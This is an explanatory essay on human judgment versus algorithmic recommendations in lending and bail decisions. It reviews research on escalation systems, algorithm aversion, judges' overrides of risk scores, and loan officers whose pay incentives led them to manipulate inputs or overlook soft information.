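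One person can have several of these roles. Züger and colleagues assign front-desk advisers mainly to the interface and corrective roles, and risk analysts mainly to the resilience role. They also find that the list does not quite cover the German process. A yellow light passes a case to a person even though nothing has broken down, so they widen the resilience role to include planned handovers. They also add a "special case handling role" for someone who recognises that the system cannot process a case and handles it another way.

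This addition exposes a weakness of escalation. A yellow light appears when the available data are inconclusive, but the man waiting for his pension would presumably have got a red light, because the data on him were clear and left out the fact that mattered. Software cannot flag doubt about a fact that nobody entered, so the system would not have sent his application to an analyst. A front-desk adviser would have had to notice the problem, and advisers can do little about a red light except ask someone else to look again. A person applying online may have no adviser. Züger and colleagues worry that further automation will leave applicants to do this work themselves.

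The same problem affects green lights. A debt counsellor told the team that the figures on some application forms looked very optimistic, and that nobody who examined the applicant's situation closely could have granted the loan. A bank that reviews only yellow cases will not catch these loans before making them. It could estimate how many mistakes it misses by sending analysts a small random sample of red and green cases.

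Crootof and colleagues warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the practice of dividing work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A 1951 list for air traffic control gave routine work to machines and improvisation to people. Combining the two creates problems of its own, although policymakers who think this way expect the combined system to have the strengths of both. The German process divides work in the same way, with software handling routine applications and analysts handling difficult ones. Problems arise at the handover because the software has to identify the difficult applications using only the data it has.

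### Bonuses, blame and self-image

Züger and colleagues identify seven factors that directly affect the person who decides. These include experience, contact with the applicant and knowledge of how the system works. Three others, incentives, fear of blame and professional self-image, can change the final decision even when the person fully understands the case.

They suggest that people will take fewer risks if a bonus or promotion depends on accurate forecasts than if it depends on total loan volume. This is plausible, but none of the interview passages they quote describes an actual bonus, and measuring the effect would require loan records.

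Rewarding accuracy is also difficult, because a bonus for low default rates replaces the pressure to lend with pressure to refuse. Suppose two analysts each receive 100 yellow cases, of which 80 would repay and 20 would default. Analyst A approves 70, of which 4 default. Analyst B approves 40, of which 1 defaults. B's default rate is 2.5% and A's is 5.7%, so B would get the bonus. But B refused 41 people who would have repaid, while A refused only 14. A decided 82 of the 100 cases correctly and B only 58. If a wrongful approval costs $5,000 and a wrongful rejection $1,000, as in the earlier example, B's mistakes cost the bank $46,000 and A's cost $34,000.

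Fear of blame can produce a similar result. Züger and colleagues write that employees who expect serious consequences for a wrong decision may examine a case for longer and be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. This encourages people to follow the software when the light is green or red. A yellow light offers no clear recommendation, so the safest choice for the analyst is probably to refuse. A loan that defaults can be traced to the analyst who approved it, while a refused applicant who would have repaid goes to another bank and is forgotten. The same fear could cause automation bias at the front desk and excessive caution among the analysts.

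Professional self-image affects how much people trust their own assessment. Most interviewees who commented on this regarded human expertise as central and superior, while others preferred the system's recommendations because they found them "more objective". The majority view deserves some scepticism because many of the interviewees were describing their own profession. A credit risk expert said that someone with ten years' experience quickly knows where to look, but speed doesn't show that the person's judgement is accurate. Züger and colleagues caution that routine can also make people careless or biased.

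Employees who act against their employer's interests do not always increase lending. The debt counsellor recalled a bank adviser who told an indebted customer to see a debt counselling service and find out about insolvency, while admitting that this was not really allowed. This was also an agency problem, because the adviser put the customer before the bank, but few people would want to prevent it.

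### Whether escalation puts the person in the right place

Züger and colleagues recommend escalation as a best practice for complex decisions, and they call human knowledge indispensable at the current level of automation. Escalation makes sense because it directs expensive human attention to the applications where the software is least reliable and gives the analyst time to find information missing from the score. But interviews cannot establish that human knowledge is indispensable. The researchers did not compare such arrangements with full automation, and they say future studies should.

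Sargeant and colleagues object that sending uncertain applications to an analyst affects some groups more than others. Models are often less certain about people from groups that are poorly represented in past lending data, for instance because their credit histories are incomplete. These applicants then face more delays and depend more often on one person's judgment.

An invented example shows that this can do harm even if the analyst has no prejudice. A bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and escalates 10% of them in one group and 30% in the other. In both groups, 70% of the escalated applicants would repay, and the analyst wrongly refuses a fifth of these. That makes 14 wrongful rejections in the first group and 42 in the second. (Escalation might still be the better choice for the second group, if the model on its own would have refused more than 42 of them.)

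Prejudice would make the difference larger. Sargeant and colleagues describe a lender who refuses an applicant even though the model predicts, with low confidence, a low risk of default. The lender may have information that the model lacks, but may also be prejudiced against the applicant, averse to algorithmic predictions, or simply averse to uncertainty.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning flag described earlier, but they do not suppose that it solves the problem, since their analysis of it includes a lender who refuses out of prejudice. Such a lender might even use the system's uncertainty as an excuse for refusing an applicant they disliked. The argument for the warning is that seeing a favourable prediction gives a lender at least one reason to doubt a bad first impression, which seeing no prediction would not. Sargeant and colleagues also want lenders to record the model's uncertainty,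 whether a warning appeared, and whether and why the person agreed with the prediction.

The German yellow light is closer to this alternative than to withholding the prediction, because the analyst sees the rating along with a colour that marks the case as doubtful. Züger and colleagues do not report which applicants get yellow lights or how often analysts refuse them, so their study can neither confirm nor refute the objection. Sargeant and colleagues argue mainly from law and hypothetical cases. The evidence they cite on how well people override algorithms comes from bail judges, and they leave to future research the question of whether warnings lead to different override rates for different groups.

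A bank could test its practice of sending yellow cases to analysts fairly cheaply. Analysts would record a verdict on every yellow case as usual, but for a random half the bank would ignore the verdict and apply a fixed cut-off to the rating. Some loans would then go to people the analyst wanted to refuse, and the bank could see whether enough of them defaulted to justify the refusals. The bank would still not learn whether applicants rejected by both the analyst and the cut-off would have repaid.

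## Why people reject an algorithm's advice, in experiments and in bail courts

Most of the German interviewees who compared human expertise with the software rated the human higher, but nobody checked whether they were right. Psychologists have studied this preference in experiments, where they know the correct answers, and economists have studied it in US bail courts, where a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

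### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of five, 361 participants played a business school admissions officer. They used real applicants' data, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict each applicant's success as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them about a statistical model that used the same data.

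Participants were first randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group predicted the results of 15 applicants and saw how far off they were. Another saw the model's 15 predictions next to the true results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose either their own predictions or the model's, but not a mix, to determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

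The model was not very accurate, missing by 22 percentiles on average, but the participants did worse, missing by 27. Relying on the model therefore paid more, $1.78 against $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than those who had not.

The result also appeared in a task where the model's lead was larger. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers and made nearly twice the model's average error. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and 610 of them saw the model do better, yet people who had seen both were among the least likely to choose it. (Counting only those who had seen the model win, the effect was statistically clear in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.)

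The effect was not always large. In one airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among them, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the result to how quickly people lose confidence in a model. In the admissions experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.7 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's. That second difference could be due to chance. People may also expect too much of a model. In an airline experiment, people with no experience of the model expected it to rank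 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly.

Loan officers find out when a loan the system approved goes bad, but not when an applicant whom they or the system refused would have repaid. An officer who reacts to the mistakes they see would therefore probably come to distrust the system's approvals and see little reason to doubt their own refusals.

### When people prefer the algorithm

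Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved:

**weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (one pound below the truth), and then gave a final guess. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would reach 152 by moving 45% of the way. People also moved further toward advice labeled as an algorithm's when they predicted song rankings (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against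 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, the researchers' average prediction was that people would prefer human advice.

The two sets of results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model make mistakes also preferred it or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past performance, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

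"Appreciation" also means only that people preferred algorithmic advice to human advice. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. They should have adopted it almost entirely, but gave it a weight of 34%. By the first section's definition, which compares reliance with accuracy, they were averse to the algorithm even though they preferred it to a human adviser. They also gave too little weight to human advice. Outside such tasks, preferences seem mixed. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split roughly equally when simply choosing between a person and an algorithm in varied settings, and that many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it.

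Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks to 70 US national security professionals and about 300 members of the public. The professionals largely ignored advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, and with algorithmic advice their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The accuracy result rests on only three events, so it is weak evidence that expertise makes people worse at using advice. But people in these experiments were less willing to rely on an algorithm when they had professional experience, had seen it fail, or were comparing it with their own judgment, and all three are true of a loan officer.

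### Four motives behind an override

A bank that sees an analyst override a recommendation does not know why. The analyst may be reacting to a visible error by the algorithm, as in the admissions experiment. If so, overrides would become more common after a conspicuous default, even in unrelated cases.

*Belief in one's own expertise* can lead people to reject an algorithm even when it has not failed. Dietvorst and colleagues varied how close a prediction had to be to earn a bonus. When any prediction within 20 percentiles earned the bonus, participants were more confident in themselves and chose the model less often, although they were no less confident in the model. An analyst might similarly be most likely to override a model in cases that feel easy. Publishing the model's accuracy might not help, because the analyst may already accept that the model is good but believe their own judgment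 is better.

People may also *want to keep some control or prove their worth*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A lender could therefore let officers change a recommended loan amount by up to 5%, which would limit the damage from bad adjustments. This is harder to apply to approvals, which are yes-or-no decisions.

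There is less evidence that people reject an algorithm's advice to prove their own worth. Participants in the 2015 experiments bet on the model more often when the alternative was another person than when it was themselves, and the researchers suggested that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. But this compares results from separate experiments, and none of the participants had a job at stake. Loan analysts do, and they may look unnecessary if they agree with every recommendation.

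Finally, the analyst may have *justified doubt*. The analyst in the nurse's case knew that the debt behind the court judgment was settled, information the model did not have. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency (2025)* lists opacity among the known causes of aversion, along with high stakes and subjective tasks. Some distrust of an opaque system is reasonable, because an analyst who cannot see why the model recommended a refusal cannot tell whether the recommendation already accounts for what the applicant said.

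Experimenters can choose a task that leaves people no good reason to doubt correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment? (2026)* compared the US public with a sample from the military academy at West Point on identifying aircraft with an algorithm's help. It counted rejecting correct advice as aversion only in the easier rounds, where people could confirm the answer by looking. The aversion rates were 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for West Point. A loan analyst can't confirm a recommendation that way and may have had good reasons to reject one that was correct, so a bank has to judge overrides over many cases.

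### How bail judges' overrides compare with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges received risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

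The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Judges who release more people usually release riskier ones, so a comparison of raw misconduct rates would mix leniency with skill. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. If the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have produced 12 cases, or 15%, the judge's discretion added 2.5 percentage points. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does scores zero, however many they release.

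Some of those 80 low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Lenders have the same problem with refused applicants. The court's shift system assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants, and Angelova and colleagues used this to compare them. For each cut-off on the risk score, they plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended a line through the points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the defendants whom some judges had detained.

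An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The comparison with random release is the less certain result. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. These figures imply a rate of only about 9% among detained defendants, which would mean that judges were jailing the safer ones. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure was 15.7%, the rate among detained defendants would have been nearly 15%, and the judges' choices would have been close to random. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain, and it held under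 several other cutoffs and definitions of misconduct.

This method measures only skill, so it would miss much of the damage from a volume incentive. A loan officer who follows the model's ranking but keeps lending further down the list would score zero, however much the extra loans cost the bank. A bank using the method would have to examine approval rates separately.

### What the better judges used

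The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups to see what distinguished stronger judges from weaker ones. The two groups had similar experience and overrode the algorithm at similar rates and in similar cases. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. The division is rough, because the weaker group includes only judges who, based on the data, were very likely to be worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group includes everyone else.

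The researchers then trained a new model to predict each group's decisions from the data that the original algorithm used. The stronger judges did better than the model's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they benefited from information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, so the extra information seems to have added mostly noise.

In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race. In court records, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. This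 resembles how participants reacted to visible errors in the admissions experiment, except that the judges responded by treating other defendants more harshly.

The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. A loan analyst who spends half a day on an application and calls the borrower is more likely to learn something useful, but also has more opportunity to be misled.

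### Following the algorithm for protection

A judge may also follow a recommendation without trusting it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, but a recommendation may have made leniency less risky for them if the release went wrong.

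By contrast, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. So if overrides fall at a bank after a scandal, that doesn't necessarily mean that staff have come to trust the model or that their decisions have improved.

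### How far the court evidence goes

The bail results do not show that judges should always defer. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI in judicial decisions and conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them. An analysis from that research found that the tool alone made more classification errors than unaided judges because it recommended cash bail too readily, so overriding it may often have been sensible.

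Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges rely too much on these tools. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Their review was not exhaustive and covers mostly US courts and a few tools. It is still useful to consider alongside European law's concern with automation bias, because safeguards against judges agreeing too easily do nothing to stop them from ignoring good advice.

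### When a person and an AI do better together

The usual reference for a wider range of tasks is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their typical spread. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

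The average conceals a large difference. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
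| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. This fits the bail study, where the minority who beat the algorithm seem to have known which extra facts mattered. Their suggestion is discouraging for a bank whose model already predicts defaults better than its analysts do, unless the analysts have information the model lacks.

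Research from 2026 supports the average but raises doubts about how widely it applies. *AutoAnalysis (2026)*, a continuously updated successor from the same research group, estimates the gain over people alone at 0.53 and the loss against the better of people alone or AI alone at −0.35. The estimated loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, combinations tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the margin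 of error includes zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

This seems to contradict the admissions experiment, in which feedback made people less likely to choose the better forecaster. The reason may be that those participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten applicants, so they could not use what they had learned about where it went wrong. Someone who decides case by case can learn to trust a model on salaried applicants and check it on the self-employed. This is difficult in lending because a loan officer may wait years to see a default, and Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

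### Telling aversion from good judgment

An observer cannot tell from the number of overrides whether someone is averse to an algorithm's advice. In the bail study, a judge's override rate did not predict performance. In a study of hiring that Angelova and colleagues cite, managers who overrode more often made worse hires. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other? (2026)* studies rules for combining a person's judgment with an AI's, and these rules can change the result only where the two disagree. If a reviewer leaves agreed cases alone, any improvement or harm they cause comes from the disagreements, so an observer has to check the outcomes of those cases.

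Among approved loans, a bank can compare those where the analyst overrode the model with those where the analyst followed it, provided it allows for the difference in risk. Applicants the model recommended declining will default more often than those it recommended approving, even if the analyst chose well. Suppose an analyst approves 100 applicants against the recommendation, and the model, whose estimates have been reliable, gave them an average default risk of 11%. If 11 default, the analyst did no better than random selection among applicants with those scores. If 5 default, the analyst probably knew something useful, and if 18 do, the stories the analyst relied on were probably misleading.

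Chance alone would typically move that count by about three in either direction, so a bank needs many cases before it assesses an individual. The bail researchers had about 600 cases per judge and still could not reliably measure most judges individually.

Refusals are harder to check. To use the bail method, a bank would have to assign files to analysts roughly at random, and some analysts would have to approve nearly everyone the model recommends. The alternative is a randomised test like the one outlined for the German yellow cases.

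## Three lenders whose staff gained from making the loan

Loan officers often earn more when a loan goes through, whereas the bail judges earned nothing by releasing a defendant. This can give loan officers a reason to resist a good recommendation even if they trust it completely. Records from three lenders show what staff did in that position. One bank let nobody override a rejection, another put some of its officers on commission for a year, and a car lender gave half of its applications to a machine.

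### A bank where officers could ask the system again

In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied consumer loans at a large European bank, probably a German one, because its rating system used the Schufa score. The working paper behind the study, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), covers 242,011 applications that 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. An officer typed in the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. The officer could not override the rejection or add soft information, but could change the entries and request a new rating.

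The officers had a clear motive to do so, because their bonus, worth up to 25% of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans and not on whether borrowers repaid. The fee for making a loan was about 20 times the extra amount they earned from a one-notch better rating, so nearly all the gain came from getting an application past the cut-off. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week.

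Berg and colleagues reproduce the entries for one €4,000 loan from the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11:

| Time | Liabilities | Monthly income | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14 | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
| 4:15 | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
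| 4:16 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Officer makes the loan |

The return to €10,000 is hard to explain as the correction of a typing error. But one file is weak evidence about a whole bank, and officers often re-entered data. They requested 1.83 ratings per application on average, and about 1.45 even for applicants who started with the best possible rating, so many of the repeats must have been innocent.

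A change in the bank's rules helps to separate the innocent repeat entries from the others. On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but kept its sales targets the same. Before the change, an application that first scored 12 passed, and officers entered it 1.93 times on average. After the change it failed, and they entered it 2.76 times. Applications that first scored 15 had just missed the old cut-off, and officers had entered them 3.23 times on average. Once the cut-off was further away, officers tried less hard with them, and the average fell to 2.73.

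The default rates make it unlikely that officers were just being honest and checking failed applications more carefully because mistakes matter more there. If they were only correcting errors, loans that reached a rating of 11 after several attempts should have been as safe as other loans rated 11. But 10.1% of the loans that took three or more entries defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those that took one or two. At the old cut-off of 14, the figures were 12.2% and 7.1%. Extra entries made no clear difference to defaults at ratings safely inside the cut-off.

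Other details fit this explanation. The applicant's first rating predicted default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not. Loans also defaulted more often when the officer had made the changes quickly, or had lowered the applicant's recorded liabilities or living costs. An officer can lower those figures by leaving something out, but needs a document to add income. The Schufa score, which officers could not edit, barely moved.

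About 16% of applications that failed at first had passed by the last entry. According to Berg and colleagues, manipulation was widespread among officers, and those with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

Some of this may not have been deliberate fraud. Suppose an applicant is unsure whether their living costs are €900 or €1,100 a month. The officer enters €1,100, sees a rejection, tries €900 and gets an approval. Either figure is defensible, but an officer who stops as soon as an application passes will tend to submit figures that make applicants look more creditworthy than they are. The default rates cannot show how many officers lied and how many only stopped at the first plausible figure that passed.

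In either case, the officers never approved a loan against the system's final recommendation, so a manager who checked the bank's overrides would have found nothing wrong. The bank's official records kept only the last entry for each application, but the researchers could see the earlier ones because a single risk-management system had archived them. Most officers didn't know about this archive.

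A person who controls the inputs can get the recommendation they want without overriding anything. The analyst who approved the nurse's loan against the recommendation left a record of the override, which the bank could later compare with the outcome. If the analyst had entered the nurse's rent as $800 instead of $1,100, the model might have put the risk below 8%, and the file would have shown only "recommended approve". The front-desk advisers at German banks who help customers with their forms are in a similar position. The bank can't tell whether an adviser fixed a customer's typing error or invented a better figure unless it keeps both versions.

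This also weakens a common argument for automation, that relying on hard information alone prevents loan officers from justifying weak loans with claims nobody can check. Officers at this bank could no longer use such claims, but they could still adjust the figures.

### An American bank that put officers on commission

Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied a change in how one of the largest US commercial banks paid some of its small-business loan officers in New England. These officers had considerable freedom. They interviewed the business owner, rated the application's risk from 1 to 10 and decided on it with the branch manager, while a computer supplied only broad guidelines for the terms.

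Until the end of 2004, all the officers received a fixed salary. In January 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half of them by 20% and added a bonus. The bonus formula weighted the dollar amount lent at 50%, and the number of loans and the speed of decisions at 25% each. Management wanted officers to go out and find new customers, as competitors' officers did.

The bank did not choose the pilot group at random. It had kept two personnel systems after a merger, and it changed the pay of the officers in one of them. Agarwal and Ben-David's working paper (2014) reports no significant differences between the two groups' applications or loans in 2004. The researchers then compared how each group changed:

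**effect = (pilot group in 2005 − pilot group in 2004) − (comparison group in 2005 − comparison group in 2004)**

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a good year for small businesses.

By this measure, commission increased the number of loans by about 31% and their average size by about 15%. Officers on commission approved 59% of applications in 2005, compared with 51% in the comparison group. They also approved more than the applicant had asked for in 17.4% of loans, compared with about 3.5% for salaried officers.

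The bank did not get the new customers it wanted. According to the paper's abstract, the officers attracted new applications, but the paper's tests show an increase of at most 0.7%, which could easily be chance, and no improvement in quality. The officers mostly lent more to people who were already applying.

In the raw figures, 5.2% of the pilot loans defaulted within a year, compared with 4.2% of the others, which is the 24% increase reported in the abstract. After adjusting for differences between officers, industries and months, Agarwal and Ben-David estimated the increase at 1.2 percentage points, or about 28%.

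These averages understate the risk of the additional lending. Suppose a salaried officer makes 100 loans and 4.3 default. On commission, the same officer makes 131 loans with a default rate of 5.5%, so about 7.2 default. The 31 extra loans have come with 2.9 extra defaults, a rate of over 9%. (Some of those defaults probably occurred among the original 100 borrowers, because officers lent them more.)

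On paper, the approved borrowers looked no riskier than before, and the bank charged them similar interest rates. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers had begun to overlook unfavourable soft information, and several results support this. Credit bureau scores had nearly twice as much influence on approvals in the pilot group as in the comparison group, while the officer's own risk rating had about a third as much influence. That rating stopped predicting which borrowers would default.

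"Overlook" could mean two things, though. An officer might learn in the interview that a business is about to lose its main customer and approve the loan anyway, or the officer might never ask. To repair the damage, a bank would need to know which happened. The bonus rewarded speed, and the pilot group decided about three days faster in a process that usually took around 40 days.

Either way, most of the missing decisions were refusals. Before the pilot, an officer could turn down an applicant who looked good on paper but gave worrying answers in person. Commission discourages this kind of refusal, known as a high-side override. The German officers manufactured favourable recommendations, whereas the American officers only had to accept favourable paperwork. The American bank's risk staff closely monitored departures from its guidelines, but such monitoring cannot reveal when an officer should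 have refused a loan and didn't.

A change in staff pay can also make a scoring model less accurate, even if the model itself stays the same. A model that the researchers fitted to the 2004 loans still predicted defaults in the comparison group in 2005, but not in the pilot group. It failed mainly on unusually large loans, because the earlier data contained few of them.

In early 2006 the risk-management division reported that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank returned everyone to a fixed salary. The extra loans may still have made money, since Agarwal and Ben-David measured defaults, not profit. With the invented costs used earlier, $5,000 for a bad loan and $1,000 for a missed good one, lending pays if the risk of default is below one in six. But these were five-year loans, and more would have defaulted after the first year.

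### A car lender that split applications between people and a machine

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied an American company that lends to car buyers with poor credit. Its average interest rate was almost 19%, and nearly a quarter of the loans in the study defaulted. The company works through car dealers, who send a customer's loan application to several lenders. The lenders' underwriters bid for the loan, and the dealer picks a bid. An underwriter therefore decides both whether to lend and at what price.

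In 2013 the company introduced software that could do all of an underwriter's work, then randomly assigned each application to the software or a human underwriter with equal probability. According to slides that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021, the random assignment covered about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit, a rise of 2.7 percentage points from 26.4% of the money invested. Their default rate was 6.8% lower, a fall of 1.6 percentage points. Many loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers estimated part of the profit, but the profit gap was almost the same (2.5 points) for loans old enough to have reached the end of their term. The machine's loans also had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the lender's gain came from borrowers paying more, although fewer of them defaulted.

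The software was fairly simple. It put the applicant's details into an equation that the company had estimated by regression, according to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues. The human underwriters used written guidelines to place each applicant in a risk tier, then set a rate that suited the tier.

People and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. The machine's advantage grew as loans became riskier or harder to predict, because people's results got worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Among borrowers in both the lowest third of credit scores and the highest third of debt relative to income, the machine's profit was 5.3 points higher. The difference was still 2.6 points among borrowers with high scores and low debts, so those two measures alone do not identify the loans on which people did equally well. These results raise doubts about automating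 easy applications and sending hard ones to an analyst, although the car lender's underwriters had much less time and information than an analyst who handles two files a day.

The clearest sign of a conflict of interest appeared at a threshold in the guidelines. If a high-risk borrower wanted a loan of more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. For a $12,000 car, the threshold is $15,000. A borrower who wants $14,950 is almost as risky as one who wants $15,050, but the underwriter can offer the first one a much lower rate without breaking a rule.

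An underwriter who wants to win the dealer's business will look for borrowers whose risk the lender's guidelines understate. Other lenders set their cutoffs at different points, so they may quote the same person a higher rate and lose the loan to the underpriced bid. The first lender then ends up with many of these borrowers. In an equation, a slightly larger loan only slightly raises the estimated risk, unless someone builds in a cutoff.

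Within one point of the 125% line, people charged about 0.17 percentage points less than the machine on loans above the line and 0.44 points less on loans below it. The people's loans just below the line went to borrowers with weaker credit and more past bankruptcies. On these loans, the machine's advantage in three-year default rates was 8 percentage points larger than on other loans nearby, and its profit was 7.5 points higher than the people's.

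The underwriters could also have gotten loans under the cutoff by overstating the car's value, much as the German officers understated debts. Jansen and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. The underwriters apparently used their discretion over the price without falsifying the data.

Indarte (2021), a Wharton finance researcher who discussed *Rise of the Machines* at a conference, raised several doubts. Complex loans may be easier to manipulate, in which case people's poor results on them would reflect motives more than ability. The study's data also covered only loans, not rejected applicants, which makes it harder to confirm that the two groups were similar at the start. A machine might also do worse in small-business lending, where soft information matters more.

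The 10.2% gap may not reflect a difference in judgment alone, because the software replaced both the underwriter's judgment and the underwriter's commission. Some of the gap might have disappeared if the company had paid its underwriters differently.

The experiment also compared people against a machine without showing them its price before they made a final decision. It therefore contains no overrides and cannot show whether human review would have raised or lowered profit. Even people who do worse than the machine on their own could improve the result if they could recognise its worst mistakes. With the same pay, however, they might mostly have cut its prices near the 125% line.

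Car dealers also have sales incentives. *Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto Loan Market* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues) studied banks that stopped letting dealers add their own markup to the interest rate and instead paid them a fixed percentage of the loan. Rates at these banks fell for customers with low credit scores and rose for those with high scores. The banks then lost market share among the customers who now got better rates and gained it among those who got worse ones, probably because dealers chose lenders partly based on their own earnings.

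### The case for paying people to sell

Paying for volume can still make sense, because an officer on a fixed salary has little financial reason to visit local businesses, follow up an enquiry or persuade a hesitant customer with good prospects. Lenders need officers to find borrowers as well as assess them, and the officer who finds a borrower often learns things that no application form covers.

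Heider and Inderst (2012), in *Loan Prospecting*, analyse this problem in a theoretical model. The bank wants the officer to find customers and report honestly on them. Paying the officer for loans made encourages the search but makes the reports less trustworthy. When competition increases, finding customers matters more, and the bank may choose to ignore soft information and approve loans on hard information alone. The bank in the model does this knowingly, whereas the American bank seems to have done it without ever deciding to.

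A modest reward for lending can also offset the caution of analysts who fear blame for defaults. Lenders are still trying to find the right amount. One in China, for example, reformed its officers' pay in 2024.

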